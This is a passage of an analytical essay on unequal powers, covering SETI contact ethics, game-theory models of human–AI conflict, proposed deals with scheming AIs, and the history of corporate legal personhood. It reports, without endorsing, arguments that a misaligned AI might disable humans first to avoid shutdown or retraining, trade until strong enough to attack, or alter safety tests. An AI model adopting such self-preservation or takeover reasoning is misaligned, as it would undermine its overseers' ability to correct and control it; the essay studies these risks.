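Scholars of Indigenous studies have criticised SETI for ranking civilisations by how advanced they are. In *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide* (2023), Shorter, TallBear and Lempert point out that Europeans regarded the peoples of the Americas as less advanced partly because they lacked writing, and that this view helped justify forcing them into servitude. They also treat contact as a long process that begins with planning. In their view, listening for signals without permission is already a kind of surveillance. That seems too strict, since listeners can't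 ask permission from a civilisation they haven't found.

Shorter and colleagues' example of James Cook is more persuasive. In 1768 the Royal Society sent him to Tahiti to observe Venus crossing the sun and told him to do no harm. The Crown separately ordered him to look for territory to claim with the consent of any inhabitants, but in 1770 he claimed the east coast of Australia without it. Shorter and colleagues conclude that explorers are rarely independent of whoever funds them, and they urge SETI to separate itself from governments, armed forces and companies. The same caution applies to a stronger party's envoy, who may be sincere but have no control over those who come later.

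Some lessons apply even when the stronger party brings no germs and wants no land. It can still do harm without malice when it changes something it doesn't fully understand. An extraterrestrial civilisation would probably know little about human bodies and societies. An AI trained on human writing would know much more, but it could still misjudge how millions of people would react to an untried change.

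Two sides can also understand the same term differently when neither is lying. Hickman and Boatright argue that mathematics would be the easiest subject to discuss with extraterrestrials, because most other meanings depend on a shared way of life. They suggest that neither side could rely on a translation unless it could also translate back from the other's language. An AI would speak human languages fluently, which might make differences in meaning harder to notice. Before agreeing to anything, people could ask it to apply words such as "harm" and "consent" to difficult cases, and insist that their own understanding settle any doubt.

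Any useful gift can create dependence, even if the giver wants nothing in return. The Nambikwara lost their bargaining power because they had no other source of steel. People who accept a stronger party's technology could reduce this danger by learning to make and repair it themselves, or by keeping up their older methods.

Promises are most at risk when the balance of power changes after they are made. Māori outnumbered Europeans by about forty to one when they agreed to the Treaty of Waitangi, and within a generation they could no longer make the government keep it. People who reach an agreement with an AI while they still control the computers it runs on could likewise lose the power to enforce it.

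## Promises between unequal parties

People who could no longer enforce an agreement would have to rely on the stronger party to keep it. They could never be certain that party was honest, so they would be safer if it also had a selfish reason to keep its word. Several writers have tried to work out when a party that cares nothing for humans would have such a reason.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same terms. If both stay silent, each will serve one year in prison, and if both confess, each will serve five. If only one confesses, he will go free and the other will serve ten years. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, since he serves nothing instead of one year if the other stays silent, and five years instead of ten if the other confesses. Both therefore confess and serve five years, although they would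 have served one if both had stayed silent.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. The two confessions form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that can be bad for every player even though none can gain by changing only his own.

Promising each other silence beforehand wouldn't help the suspects, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. A commitment is credible only if the person who makes it will want to keep it when the time comes. People often arrange this by giving themselves something to lose, as a tenant does when she pays a deposit. Great power makes such arrangements harder. A deposit gives a landlord no security if the tenant can take it back whenever she likes, and a party that no court can control is in much the same position as that tenant.

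### Why humans and AI might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AGI will probably face a prisoner's dilemma under present law. They consider a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ at least partly from what people want. It can predict what others will do and plan accordingly. It is also moderately powerful, so it might defeat humanity but would run a serious risk by trying.

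Such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to retrain or replace it, since an AI that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would support the company. The AI can't achieve its goals once people have shut it down, so it has a reason to disable them first. People who understand this have a further reason to act quickly.

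In the model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so humans could attack the AI just by retraining it.

| Present law | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

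If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

The numbers are invented, and the dilemma depends only on their order. That order reflects the assumptions that the winner of a war takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys a great deal, and that striking first is an advantage. Under other assumptions the dilemma disappears. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, for example, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. An AI that didn't mind being shut down would also have little reason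 to strike first.

### Why punishment and protection are not enough

Governments usually deter violence by threatening to punish it. This wouldn't work on an AI that already expects people to shut it down, because they have nothing worse to threaten it with. Similarly, a murderer who already faces execution has little reason to avoid a second murder.

Governments could instead protect the AI, for instance by forbidding its owner to delete it or change its goals without its consent. The owner could still make it work all day for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an AI in this position would get a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, and that its owners would get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by going to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by ignoring it, which would give them 3,000. The result is peace, but humans would be in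 more danger if they became kinder and left the AI alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and keep more than 3,000 to make the arrangement worthwhile for themselves. They can do both if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth only 3,999, even though the two sides would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

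A deeper problem with protective rights is that humans lose whatever the AI gains from them. People would always be tempted to revoke the rights, and an AI that expected this would attack first. The temptation would be strongest if the AI were becoming more powerful, because people would have a better chance of winning a war now than later. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

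### How small trades could keep the peace

Ordinary buying and selling can also be a prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who has received the goods does best by refusing to pay, and a seller who has received the money does best by keeping the goods. Salib and Goldstein give each side a payoff of 3 if both perform, 1 if neither does, and 5 to a party that cheats a partner who has performed. If the victim can sue, the cheat must pay compensation and legal costs, which reduces the payoff from cheating to 2. Both sides then do better by keeping the bargain, and they rarely need to go to court.

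A contract between an AI and humanity not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because if one side broke it, no working court would remain to hear the case. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which corporations can already do. The right to make contracts would be worth little to an AI without the other two. If it couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it couldn't sue, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

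Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But the two sides can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends their dealings for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could have by attacking.

| With rights to trade | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | Each more than 5,000 |

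The AI now does better by trading if humans trade, but attacking is still its best choice if it expects them to attack. Mutual war therefore remains an equilibrium alongside mutual trade, and each side has to be confident that the other will choose trade. Salib and Goldstein think laws granting these rights would help create that confidence.

The rights would also make punishment possible. An AI with savings and customers has something to lose, so a court could fine it or ban it from a market.

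Reputation might partly replace courts as a reason to keep promises. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan points out that most buyers never sue anyone and rely on sellers wanting to keep their good name. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that larger economies need courts to back it up. A stronger party that dealt only with humans might also have no other customers whose opinion mattered to it.

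### How much the trading model proves

Salib and Goldstein count a distant trade as worth as much as one today. They say that dropping this assumption would in general just mean that more trades were necessary, but this is true only if the two sides are very patient. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, an endless series of trades worth 3 has a total value of

3/(1 − *d*).

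This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. If each trade counts for even 0.1% less than the previous one, the total never passes 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. Trades made minutes apart might meet the condition, but yearly ones almost certainly wouldn't.

The argument also depends on nobody knowing which trade will be the last. A party that knows when the dealings will end has no trade after that date to protect by keeping its word, so a fixed-term bargain is less safe near its end.

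A patient AI might also trade until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. They suggest making its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were losing a war, which would make victory less valuable to the AI. Salib and Goldstein add that rights would at worst delay a conflict that was otherwise practically certain. That follows from their first table, but if people could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, the wealth it gained from them would make it more dangerous.

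The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from relations between groups of humans, neither of which could replace the other with machines. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries also suggest that it reduces conflict, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

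Inequality of power weakens this argument, as it weakens justice based on mutual advantage. Salib and Goldstein describe two evenly matched sides in a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting and would prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. But if one side had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2%, it would have no reason to leave the other with more than about 7%. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference if the stronger side could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

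### What humans would have to sell

Humans could sell land, minerals and computers, but only once. After that they would depend on selling their labour, which seems worthless if an AI can do every job better. Salib and Goldstein answer that people may keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they give up less by doing them than the AI would.

In their example, a lawyer called Alice earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant called Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is better at the job, but doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. An AI might similarly pay humans to maintain its servers because it had more valuable uses for its own computing power.

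This works only if humans don't consume whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could hire people and pay them in medicines or electricity, because people can live without AI chips. But people need energy to survive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Even where humans can trade with an AI, they may not earn enough to live on. Suppose a robot uses 2 units of energy to do a day's maintenance, while a human needs 10 units a day for food and heating. The AI has no reason to pay the human more than the 2 units it would save. Working horses had the same problem. Farmers with tractors could still have found jobs for horses, but few of those jobs were worth the cost of feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

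Comparative advantage is a reason to trade instead of doing everything oneself, but not instead of stealing. For example, Alice would save $300 if she could force Betty to work for nothing.

### When a predator holds back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. It could steal the zinc, but if humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by letting it pass, their threat to punish is credible and the AI buys the zinc instead. Thompson then removes humanity's protections from the model one at a time.

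Suppose first that no government can punish the AI, but equally strong rival AIs control other regions. If the AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a region where the local AI takes less. The AI therefore does better if it takes a moderate share and people stay, so competition between the AIs gives people a little protection.

If people have nowhere else to go, the AI has what economists call an encompassing interest in their output, because it gains when they produce more. Suppose it could take 100 this year by seizing everything, but only 20 a year afterwards, since people would have little reason to work. A tax would bring it 60 every year. In general, with *S* for the initial seizure, *s* for what it could seize in each later year, *T* for the tax and *d* for the value of next year's income relative to this year's, taxing is at least as good as seizing if

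*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With these numbers, the AI will tax people if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. It never buys anything from them. Thompson agrees that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some work, but in this case that advantage only gives the AI something to tax.

In the last case, the AI has a single chance to take from humans and no stake in their future. People can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay them in advance. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. This trade on credit still requires some patience from the AI, which pays now and receives its zinc later.

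Thompson writes that human welfare worsens at each step, but his own payoffs don't show this. By his figures, humans lose as much to a competing AI that takes a moderate share as to a monopolist that taxes them. When the AI buys on credit, humans do as well as they would under free trade. Their security does get worse, since they have fewer ways left to restrain the AI.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But a patient AI would have more reason to invest in machines that could replace human workers, and once it had those machines, it would lose nothing by taking everything the workers had.

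The credit argument is also weak because people can withhold their work only if nobody can force them to do it. Thompson argues that a patient slave owner would provide food, health care and education as long as these raised output. But slave owners often had different incentives. Many Caribbean sugar planters in the eighteenth century found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep alive the people they had already enslaved. An arrangement can therefore satisfy Thompson's model and still be one that nobody should accept willingly.

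### Encounters with no second round

Repeated trade can't do much to restrain a civilisation 1,000 light years away, because each exchange of messages takes 2,000 years. If a first encounter is effectively a game played only once, people have to decide how to act without any history of dealings with the other side.

In 2024 two psychologists at the University of Haifa, Fischer and Avrashi, in *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, studied such encounters using a measure they call strategic similarity. It is the probability, as one player sees it, that the other will make the same choice. A player who is certain that the other will do the same should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual conflict. A player who expects the opposite choice should attack. If *p* is the probability of the same choice,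 the payoffs under present law in Salib and Goldstein's model favour cooperation when

3,000*p* > 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 71%.

Many game theorists would reject this reasoning. If the other side decides independently, one's own choice can't affect its decision, and attacking is still better whatever the other side does. The rule treats one's own choice as evidence about the other's, which makes most sense when the two think alike for a common reason. Fischer and Avrashi report that the rule predicts human choices well in experiments. Extraterrestrials might not reason this way.

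To find a policy for an unknown game, Fischer and Avrashi had a computer generate 100,000 games. Each side had two choices, and the payoffs were random whole numbers from 0 to 100. For each side, they tried 11 estimates of the probability that both sides would make similar choices, from 0% to 100%. On average, humans did best when they put this probability at 50% and the extraterrestrials put it at 100%. That combination gave humans the best available result in 73% of the games.

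The first half of this result is less informative than it looks, because assuming 50% means treating the other side's choice as a coin toss, which is natural when one knows nothing about it. The result also depends on random payoffs, but a real encounter wouldn't be drawn at random from all possible games, and a much stronger party might have little to lose in any of them.

Fischer and Avrashi draw three rules for messages from their result:

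- Don't state human goals or intentions, whether friendly or hostile, because they may reveal a difference.
- Leave out human biology, history and achievements for the same reason.
- Send an assortment of neutral signals that indicate similarity, such as simple images with no particular content.

The plaque Apollo 11 left on the Moon, which says its crew "came in peace", breaks the first rule, and the golden records on the Voyager probes break the second.

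This advice is somewhat dishonest, since humans would try to make the other side certain of a similarity that humans themselves rated at 50%. Extraterrestrials could do the same, as Fischer and Avrashi point out, so people couldn't assume that a signal of similarity was honest.

Fischer and Avrashi advise people to be cautious in their own decisions, for example by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A player who follows that rule in a prisoner's dilemma will always attack, because the worst result of attacking is better than the worst result of cooperating. If both sides followed the rule to avoid disaster, they could therefore help cause one.

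### Can AI systems trust humans?

Humans are currently the stronger party in dealings with AI, and an AI has reason to ask whether they will keep their word. Some researchers want to offer misaligned AIs money or computing time in return for useful work or evidence of their own misbehaviour. For example, an AI might admit that it had altered tests of how dangerous it was. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concentrates on AIs too weak to have a good chance of taking over. These AIs might accept a modest offer because they have few alternatives, and they could help people stop more dangerous systems later.

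Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks an AI can make one without being conscious, as long as it acts as though it can, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* The other party to the deal is harder to identify, because a promise by one copy of a model, in one conversation, might not bind the other copies.

Trust is a harder problem. Developers routinely place AIs in invented situations to see how they behave, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that they also control much of what an AI sees and believes. An AI that receives a genuine offer may therefore reasonably suspect another test. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that people will keep their promise, they have to promise four times as much to make the offer as attractive as one it fully trusted.

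Researchers have begun to test such offers. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to them. In one version, they promised to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the money. But the promise of a donation changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, so the experiment gives little reason to think that payment was what mattered to Claude.

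Payment could also encourage scheming. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme so that it could sell the evidence later. Salib raises the opposite worry, that confessing would leave the AI worse off. Its developers would probably retrain it or keep it out of use, so it would lose the chance to make the long series of trades on which his own argument depends.

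*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests focusing on deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on long-term human promises. This fits the general case for small trades, since a party that has already been paid needs less trust.

Other proposals try to make human promises more believable. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that people should be able to negotiate credibly with AIs whose goals differ from theirs. He and two colleagues have proposed that companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach a special tag to genuine offers, never use the tag in a test, and compensate AIs it had deceived for safety research. The company could then continue most of its tests, many of which depend on deception. But the AI would have to trust the tag, and a dishonest company could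 forge one. A public record of payments would be better evidence if the AI could verify it.

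## How law made room for corporations

Long before computers existed, corporations held the rights that Salib and Goldstein would give to AIs. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that every corporation could own land, make contracts, and sue and be sued, according to *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*. Lawmakers have spent centuries working out how to give these rights to non-human agents and how to restrain the agents that misuse them. They worked piecemeal, usually to solve a practical problem.

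### Bodies that outlive their members

In ancient Rome, business partners owned their firm's property personally, so when one died or went bankrupt, the others had to reorganise the whole firm. About 300 BC, a more durable kind of body appeared, the *societas publicanorum*, which owned property and made contracts in its own name. Investors could leave while it went on mining, building ships or collecting taxes. Medieval monasteries also needed to own property in their own name because, as Kurki explains in *Legal Personhood*, monks could not own any themselves.

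A corporation is hard to punish. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV described corporate bodies as fictional persons, which had no soul or will and so could not be excommunicated. The American philosopher Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, points out that this did not protect the members, since the Church could excommunicate each of them individually. The shareholders of a modern company are much harder to punish individually, because they are numerous and keep changing.

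As national states grew stronger, their rulers came to see guilds, towns and religious orders as rivals. From about the fifteenth century, English lawyers held that no group could act as a corporation without permission from the Crown. The Crown could therefore attach conditions to a charter, but it could also abuse its power to revoke one. *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017) describes how James II revoked the charters of English towns to gain control of parliamentary elections, which helped provoke the revolution that removed him in 1688.

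### Companies with armies

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, and its Dutch counterpart, founded in 1602, raised money by selling shares and came to hold powers close to those of states. The Dutch company could make treaties, build forts and keep soldiers in Asia. In 1621 its forces killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. The English company took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765 and later ruled much of India.

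Both companies owed their existence to a government, but this gave the governments less control than one might expect. The East India Company lost its charter in 1697 to a new company formed by its rivals. As Lamoreaux and Novak recount, it then made large, well-timed payments to the government and merged with the new company. In 1773 Parliament passed the Tea Act, partly to rescue the company from its debts, and began to supervise its rule in India. Parliament took over the government of India only in 1858, after a major rebellion, and dissolved the company in 1874.

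The charters offered even less protection to the people the companies ruled. Shareholders and ministers could bargain over the terms, but the inhabitants of Banda and Bengal had no say in them.

### Charters for everyone

After independence, American states used charters to get roads, bridges and banks without raising taxes. A charter often included a monopoly, and legislatures sometimes changed the terms when voters objected. New Hampshire went further and tried to take control of Dartmouth College by enlarging its board and letting the governor appoint trustees. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the college's charter was a contract, which the state could not change without the college's consent.

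Dartmouth's trustees won their case against New Hampshire because the college's charter did not reserve the state's right to amend it. States soon began putting that reservation in each new charter. This gave them back control, but a charter that the state may rewrite is a weaker promise to whoever relies on it. Anyone who grants rights to a powerful agent faces the same choice between keeping the power to change those rights and making a firmer promise.

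Legislatures also gave charters to political allies. In the 1830s New York's legislature received about 70 petitions a year for new banks and granted roughly a tenth. Reformers wanted general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met published conditions form a corporation by registering it. Twenty-seven states had such laws for manufacturers by 1860.

Early laws in Ohio, Massachusetts and Illinois limited how much capital a company could raise, and Pennsylvania limited a company's life to 20 years. Businesses preferred to ask for special charters with better terms. Fewer than a dozen companies used Pennsylvania's 1849 law in its first five years, but in 1855 alone the legislature passed 196 private acts granting or amending company charters. State after state then banned special charters in its constitution.

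Companies could still look for a state with looser rules. New Jersey set no limit on capital from 1875, and in 1888 and 1889 it let corporations own shares in other corporations, which made mergers much easier. Large firms registered there and the state's revenue rose sharply. New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, lost revenue and loosened them again, but by then Delaware, which had copied its law and charged lower fees, had won most of the business.

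Limited liability developed separately. It means shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. According to Kurki, scholars disagree about whether it began with the East India companies, in the 1850s, or as late as the 1930s. Limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run. It also shifts some of the risk to people the company injures, who never agreed to bear it.

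### Theories of the corporation

Lawyers have explained corporations in three main ways, which support different claims about their rights.

| Theory | What a corporation is | Which rights it may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or concession | A creation of the law | Only those that the law grants |
| Aggregate | People acting together | Those of its members, exercised through it |
| Real entity | A group that exists in its own right and that the law merely recognises | Rights of its own, which need not match those of humans |

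Marshall gave the classic statement of the first theory in the Dartmouth case, where he described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) observes that scholars have given this sentence and the next one an almost magical importance.

In US constitutional law, the idea that corporations are persons has mostly limited their rights, though critics of corporate rights often blame it for them. In 1809 the Bank of the United States wanted to sue a Georgia tax collector, Peter Deveaux, who had seized money from its Savannah branch. It wanted to use the federal courts, which the Constitution opened to disputes between citizens of different states. Deveaux's lawyer argued that the bank was a separate person, with no claim to its members' rights. Chief Justice Marshall agreed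 that a corporation was not a citizen, but he let the bank sue because its members were citizens. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* finds the same pattern in most later cases, and Blair and Pollman (2015), in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, likewise conclude that the Supreme Court has long derived corporate rights from those of the people involved.

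*Santa Clara Co. v. South. Pac. Railroad* (1886) is famous for the idea that the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause covers corporations, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide that question in the case. California had taxed a railway's property, and the company claimed to be a "person" protected by the clause. Before oral argument, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that all the justices thought the clause applied to these corporations and did not want to hear argument about it. The court's published report printed his remark ahead of the opinion, which decided the case on a narrower point about taxing the railway's fences.

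Later judges treated Waite's remark as settled law but applied it narrowly. Lamoreaux and Novak argue that the aim was to protect shareholders' property from discriminatory taxes. The court later said that the liberty in the same amendment belongs to natural persons, not artificial ones. It also held, in 1869 and 1888, that corporations do not have the privileges of citizens, so a state could still refuse entry to a company from elsewhere.

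In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the court struck down a ban on election spending by corporations and unions that was independent of the candidates. The majority protected corporations as "associations of citizens", which is the aggregate theory, and never called them people. That description suits a campaign group whose members joined to promote a cause, but it is less convincing for a large company, where many shareholders own their shares through a pension fund and have never agreed to the company's political views.

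### Dewey's answer

Dewey thought that courts could manage without any of these theories. He argued in 1926 that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, namely something that has rights and duties. A legal person needn't resemble a human being, just as a dry wine needn't resemble a dry solid. He proposed looking at consequences instead. Rights and duties change how a corporation behaves, but not how trees or molecules do, so it makes sense to give a corporation rights and duties.

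He also showed that people had used every theory for opposite purposes. Some called trade unions real persons to make them pay damages, while others used the same theory to defend the independence of groups from outside control. The concession theory can restrict a corporation to what its charter allows, but a legislature can write a very broad charter.

Dewey's approach works well for corporations. A court can decide whether a company may own a warehouse by considering the consequences, and judges had done this for centuries without agreeing on what a company is. But someone still has to decide which consequences matter. His approach also leaves aside moral status, which matters little for a company but would matter for an AI or an extraterrestrial that might suffer.

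### Limits on what a corporation may do

Legislatures granted corporations rights one at a time. New York let churches incorporate in 1784 but capped their income from rent at £1,200 a year. Corporations could own property but not vote, and in many places they could not spend money on elections. Montana banned such spending in 1912, after mine owners known as the Copper Kings had long dominated the state. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 on the basis of Citizens United (Thomas 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Legislatures had kept companies out of elections by granting rights one by one, but judges then derived a right to spend on elections from the rights of the companies' members.

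A charter also listed the company's purposes, and anything the company did beyond them was *ultra vires* (beyond its powers) and void. In 1875 Britain's highest court applied this rule to the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company, which existed to make railway carriages and had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The judges held that the contract was void and that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make it valid. The rule kept the company to its stated business, but the builder of the railway, who had relied on the contract, lost his claim. Lawyers then began drafting lists of purposes that covered almost every kind of business. Since 2009, the purposes of a new British company have been unlimited unless its constitution limits them.

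### Making corporations answer for harm

Registration gives a corporation a name and a legal address, so an injured person knows whom to sue and where to send the papers. Registration is less useful if people cannot tell from the address who is in charge. A single-storey building in Wilmington, Delaware, has served as the legal address of more than 285,000 companies. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

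Courts can enforce a judgment by seizing a company's assets, and they can punish the humans who run it. Indian courts tried both after December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. When the parent company ignored a criminal summons, a court seized its shares in the subsidiary, and the proceeds from selling them helped pay for a hospital. After that, Union Carbide had little left in India for a court to take.

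Police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, when he visited Bhopal days after the leak, but he left the country on bail and never returned to stand trial. In 2010 a court sentenced seven of the Indian managers of the company's subsidiary to two years in prison. When a company operates across borders, the officers a court can reach may not be the ones who made the important decisions.

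Limited liability creates a further problem, because owners can put a dangerous business into a company with almost no money. Courts sometimes respond by piercing the corporate veil, which means ignoring the company's separate personality and making its owners pay. They do this mainly when owners have used the company for fraud. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The man behind the business had divided its taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone was not enough to make him personally liable. Piercing the veil therefore deters crude abuse, but a careful owner can often avoid personal liability.

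### Expelling and dissolving corporations

A state can usually dissolve a corporation it created, and it can expel one that another state created. Texas expelled the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, an affiliate of Standard Oil, for breaking its antitrust laws, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1900. The company reorganised and got a new licence within months. Texas had to prosecute it again, and collected about $1.8 million in penalties in 1909.

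By the 1920s states rarely tried to expel large companies. Lamoreaux and Novak explain that the courts still allowed it, but states found it increasingly hard to act against a national business without damaging their own economies. Breaking up a company can do less damage than destroying it. Standard Oil's refineries, for example, kept running when the federal government had the company divided into 34 companies in 1911.

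### From convenience to political power

A darker reading of this history is that lawmakers let corporations own property because it was convenient, property made some of them rich, and they used their wealth to influence the laws that were supposed to restrain them. The East India Company's payments in the 1690s are an early example. New Jersey shows that a company doesn't need to bribe anyone, because a government that depends on its fees has its own reason to relax the rules.

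Outside groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 US federal elections, almost 12 times as much as in 2008, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026). About $1.9 billion of election spending in 2024 came from groups that don't have to name their donors. But these figures overstate the role of companies. The law professor Justin Levitt says that wealthy individuals such as Elon Musk spend far more than companies do.

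Lamoreaux and Novak deny that the growth was inevitable. They argue that Americans long held corporations to higher standards than individuals and kept inventing ways to regulate them, including antitrust law and public commissions. They call Citizens United a sharp break with two centuries of history, whereas *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* describes it as following the court's usual approach. Both descriptions can be true. Judges had long looked past the corporation to the rights of its members, but mainly to protect property and then, from the 1950s, to protect members of civil rights organisations from retaliation. In 2010 they used the same method to give ordinary businesses a large role in elections.

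Two states are now trying to take that role back by reviving the concession theory. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, devised the strategy and sets it out in *Transparent Election Initiative* (2025). A state removes election spending from the powers its corporation law grants, rather than forbidding companies to spend. A draft of Hawaii's law, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), calls the creation of a corporation "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right". The governor signed the law in May 2026.

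In November about 65% of Montana's voters approved a similar measure, which takes effect in January 2027. A company that spends money on the state's elections will lose its limited liability and perpetual existence there, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*. The law firm thinks the measure clearly conflicts with Citizens United. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) announced a lawsuit against Hawaii on the same ground. Bradley Smith, a former member of the Federal Election Commission, expects courts to reject the strategy as a play on words. If such laws take effect, he adds, companies might leave the state instead of giving up political spending. If he is right about the courts, states will have created agents whose powers they can no longer fully withdraw,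 despite reserving the right to.

### How much carries over to superior intelligences

A corporation is easier to control than a superior intelligence because it consists of humans. Its directors can go to prison, and other humans can understand its plans. Orts (2026) argues in *People and Persons* that AI, by contrast, consists of processed traces of past human communication.

Corporations won most of their constitutional rights by arguing that the rights of their human members should extend to them. An AI or an extraterrestrial civilisation has no human members, so it would have to claim rights of its own, unless it acted through a company, as some proposals for AI suggest.

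Corporations also depend on the state to recognize them as legal entities, enforce their contracts in court and protect their property. Some of the mechanisms that restrain corporations work only because of this dependence, while others require only human cooperation.

| Mechanism | What it requires | An AI on Earth | A civilisation 1,000 light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights granted singly | It wants something that only people can grant | Works if it wants to trade legally | Probably has little effect |
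| Stated purposes | People refuse to carry out anything else | Works while it has to act through people | Works for acts on Earth |
| Registration | It has a stable identity | Difficult if it runs as many copies | People may know only where a signal came from |
| Seizure of assets | It has property within reach | Works for its money and computers | Works only for what it owns on Earth |
| Answerable officers | Humans act for it | Reaches its owners and operators | Reaches only its helpers on Earth |
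| Piercing the veil | Someone stands behind it | May reach its developer | Reaches nobody |
| Dissolution | People control what keeps it running | Works until it escapes that control | People can only stop dealing with it |

The rule about stated purposes may be the most useful of these for dealing with a distant civilisation, although company law has largely abandoned it. A human court could declare that an agreement covers certain acts and that anything further is void. The order would bind the people on Earth who would otherwise carry out the further acts, so the court would not have to force the civilisation to do anything. A government could also punish a grid operator who gave an AI more electricity than the AI's agreement allowed. This protection would fail if the stronger party could act without human help or persuade enough people to ignore the court.

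Seizing an agent's assets or dissolving it requires people to overpower it or control something it needs. These measures could work on an AI whose computers people still control, but they would give little protection against one that could already defend itself.

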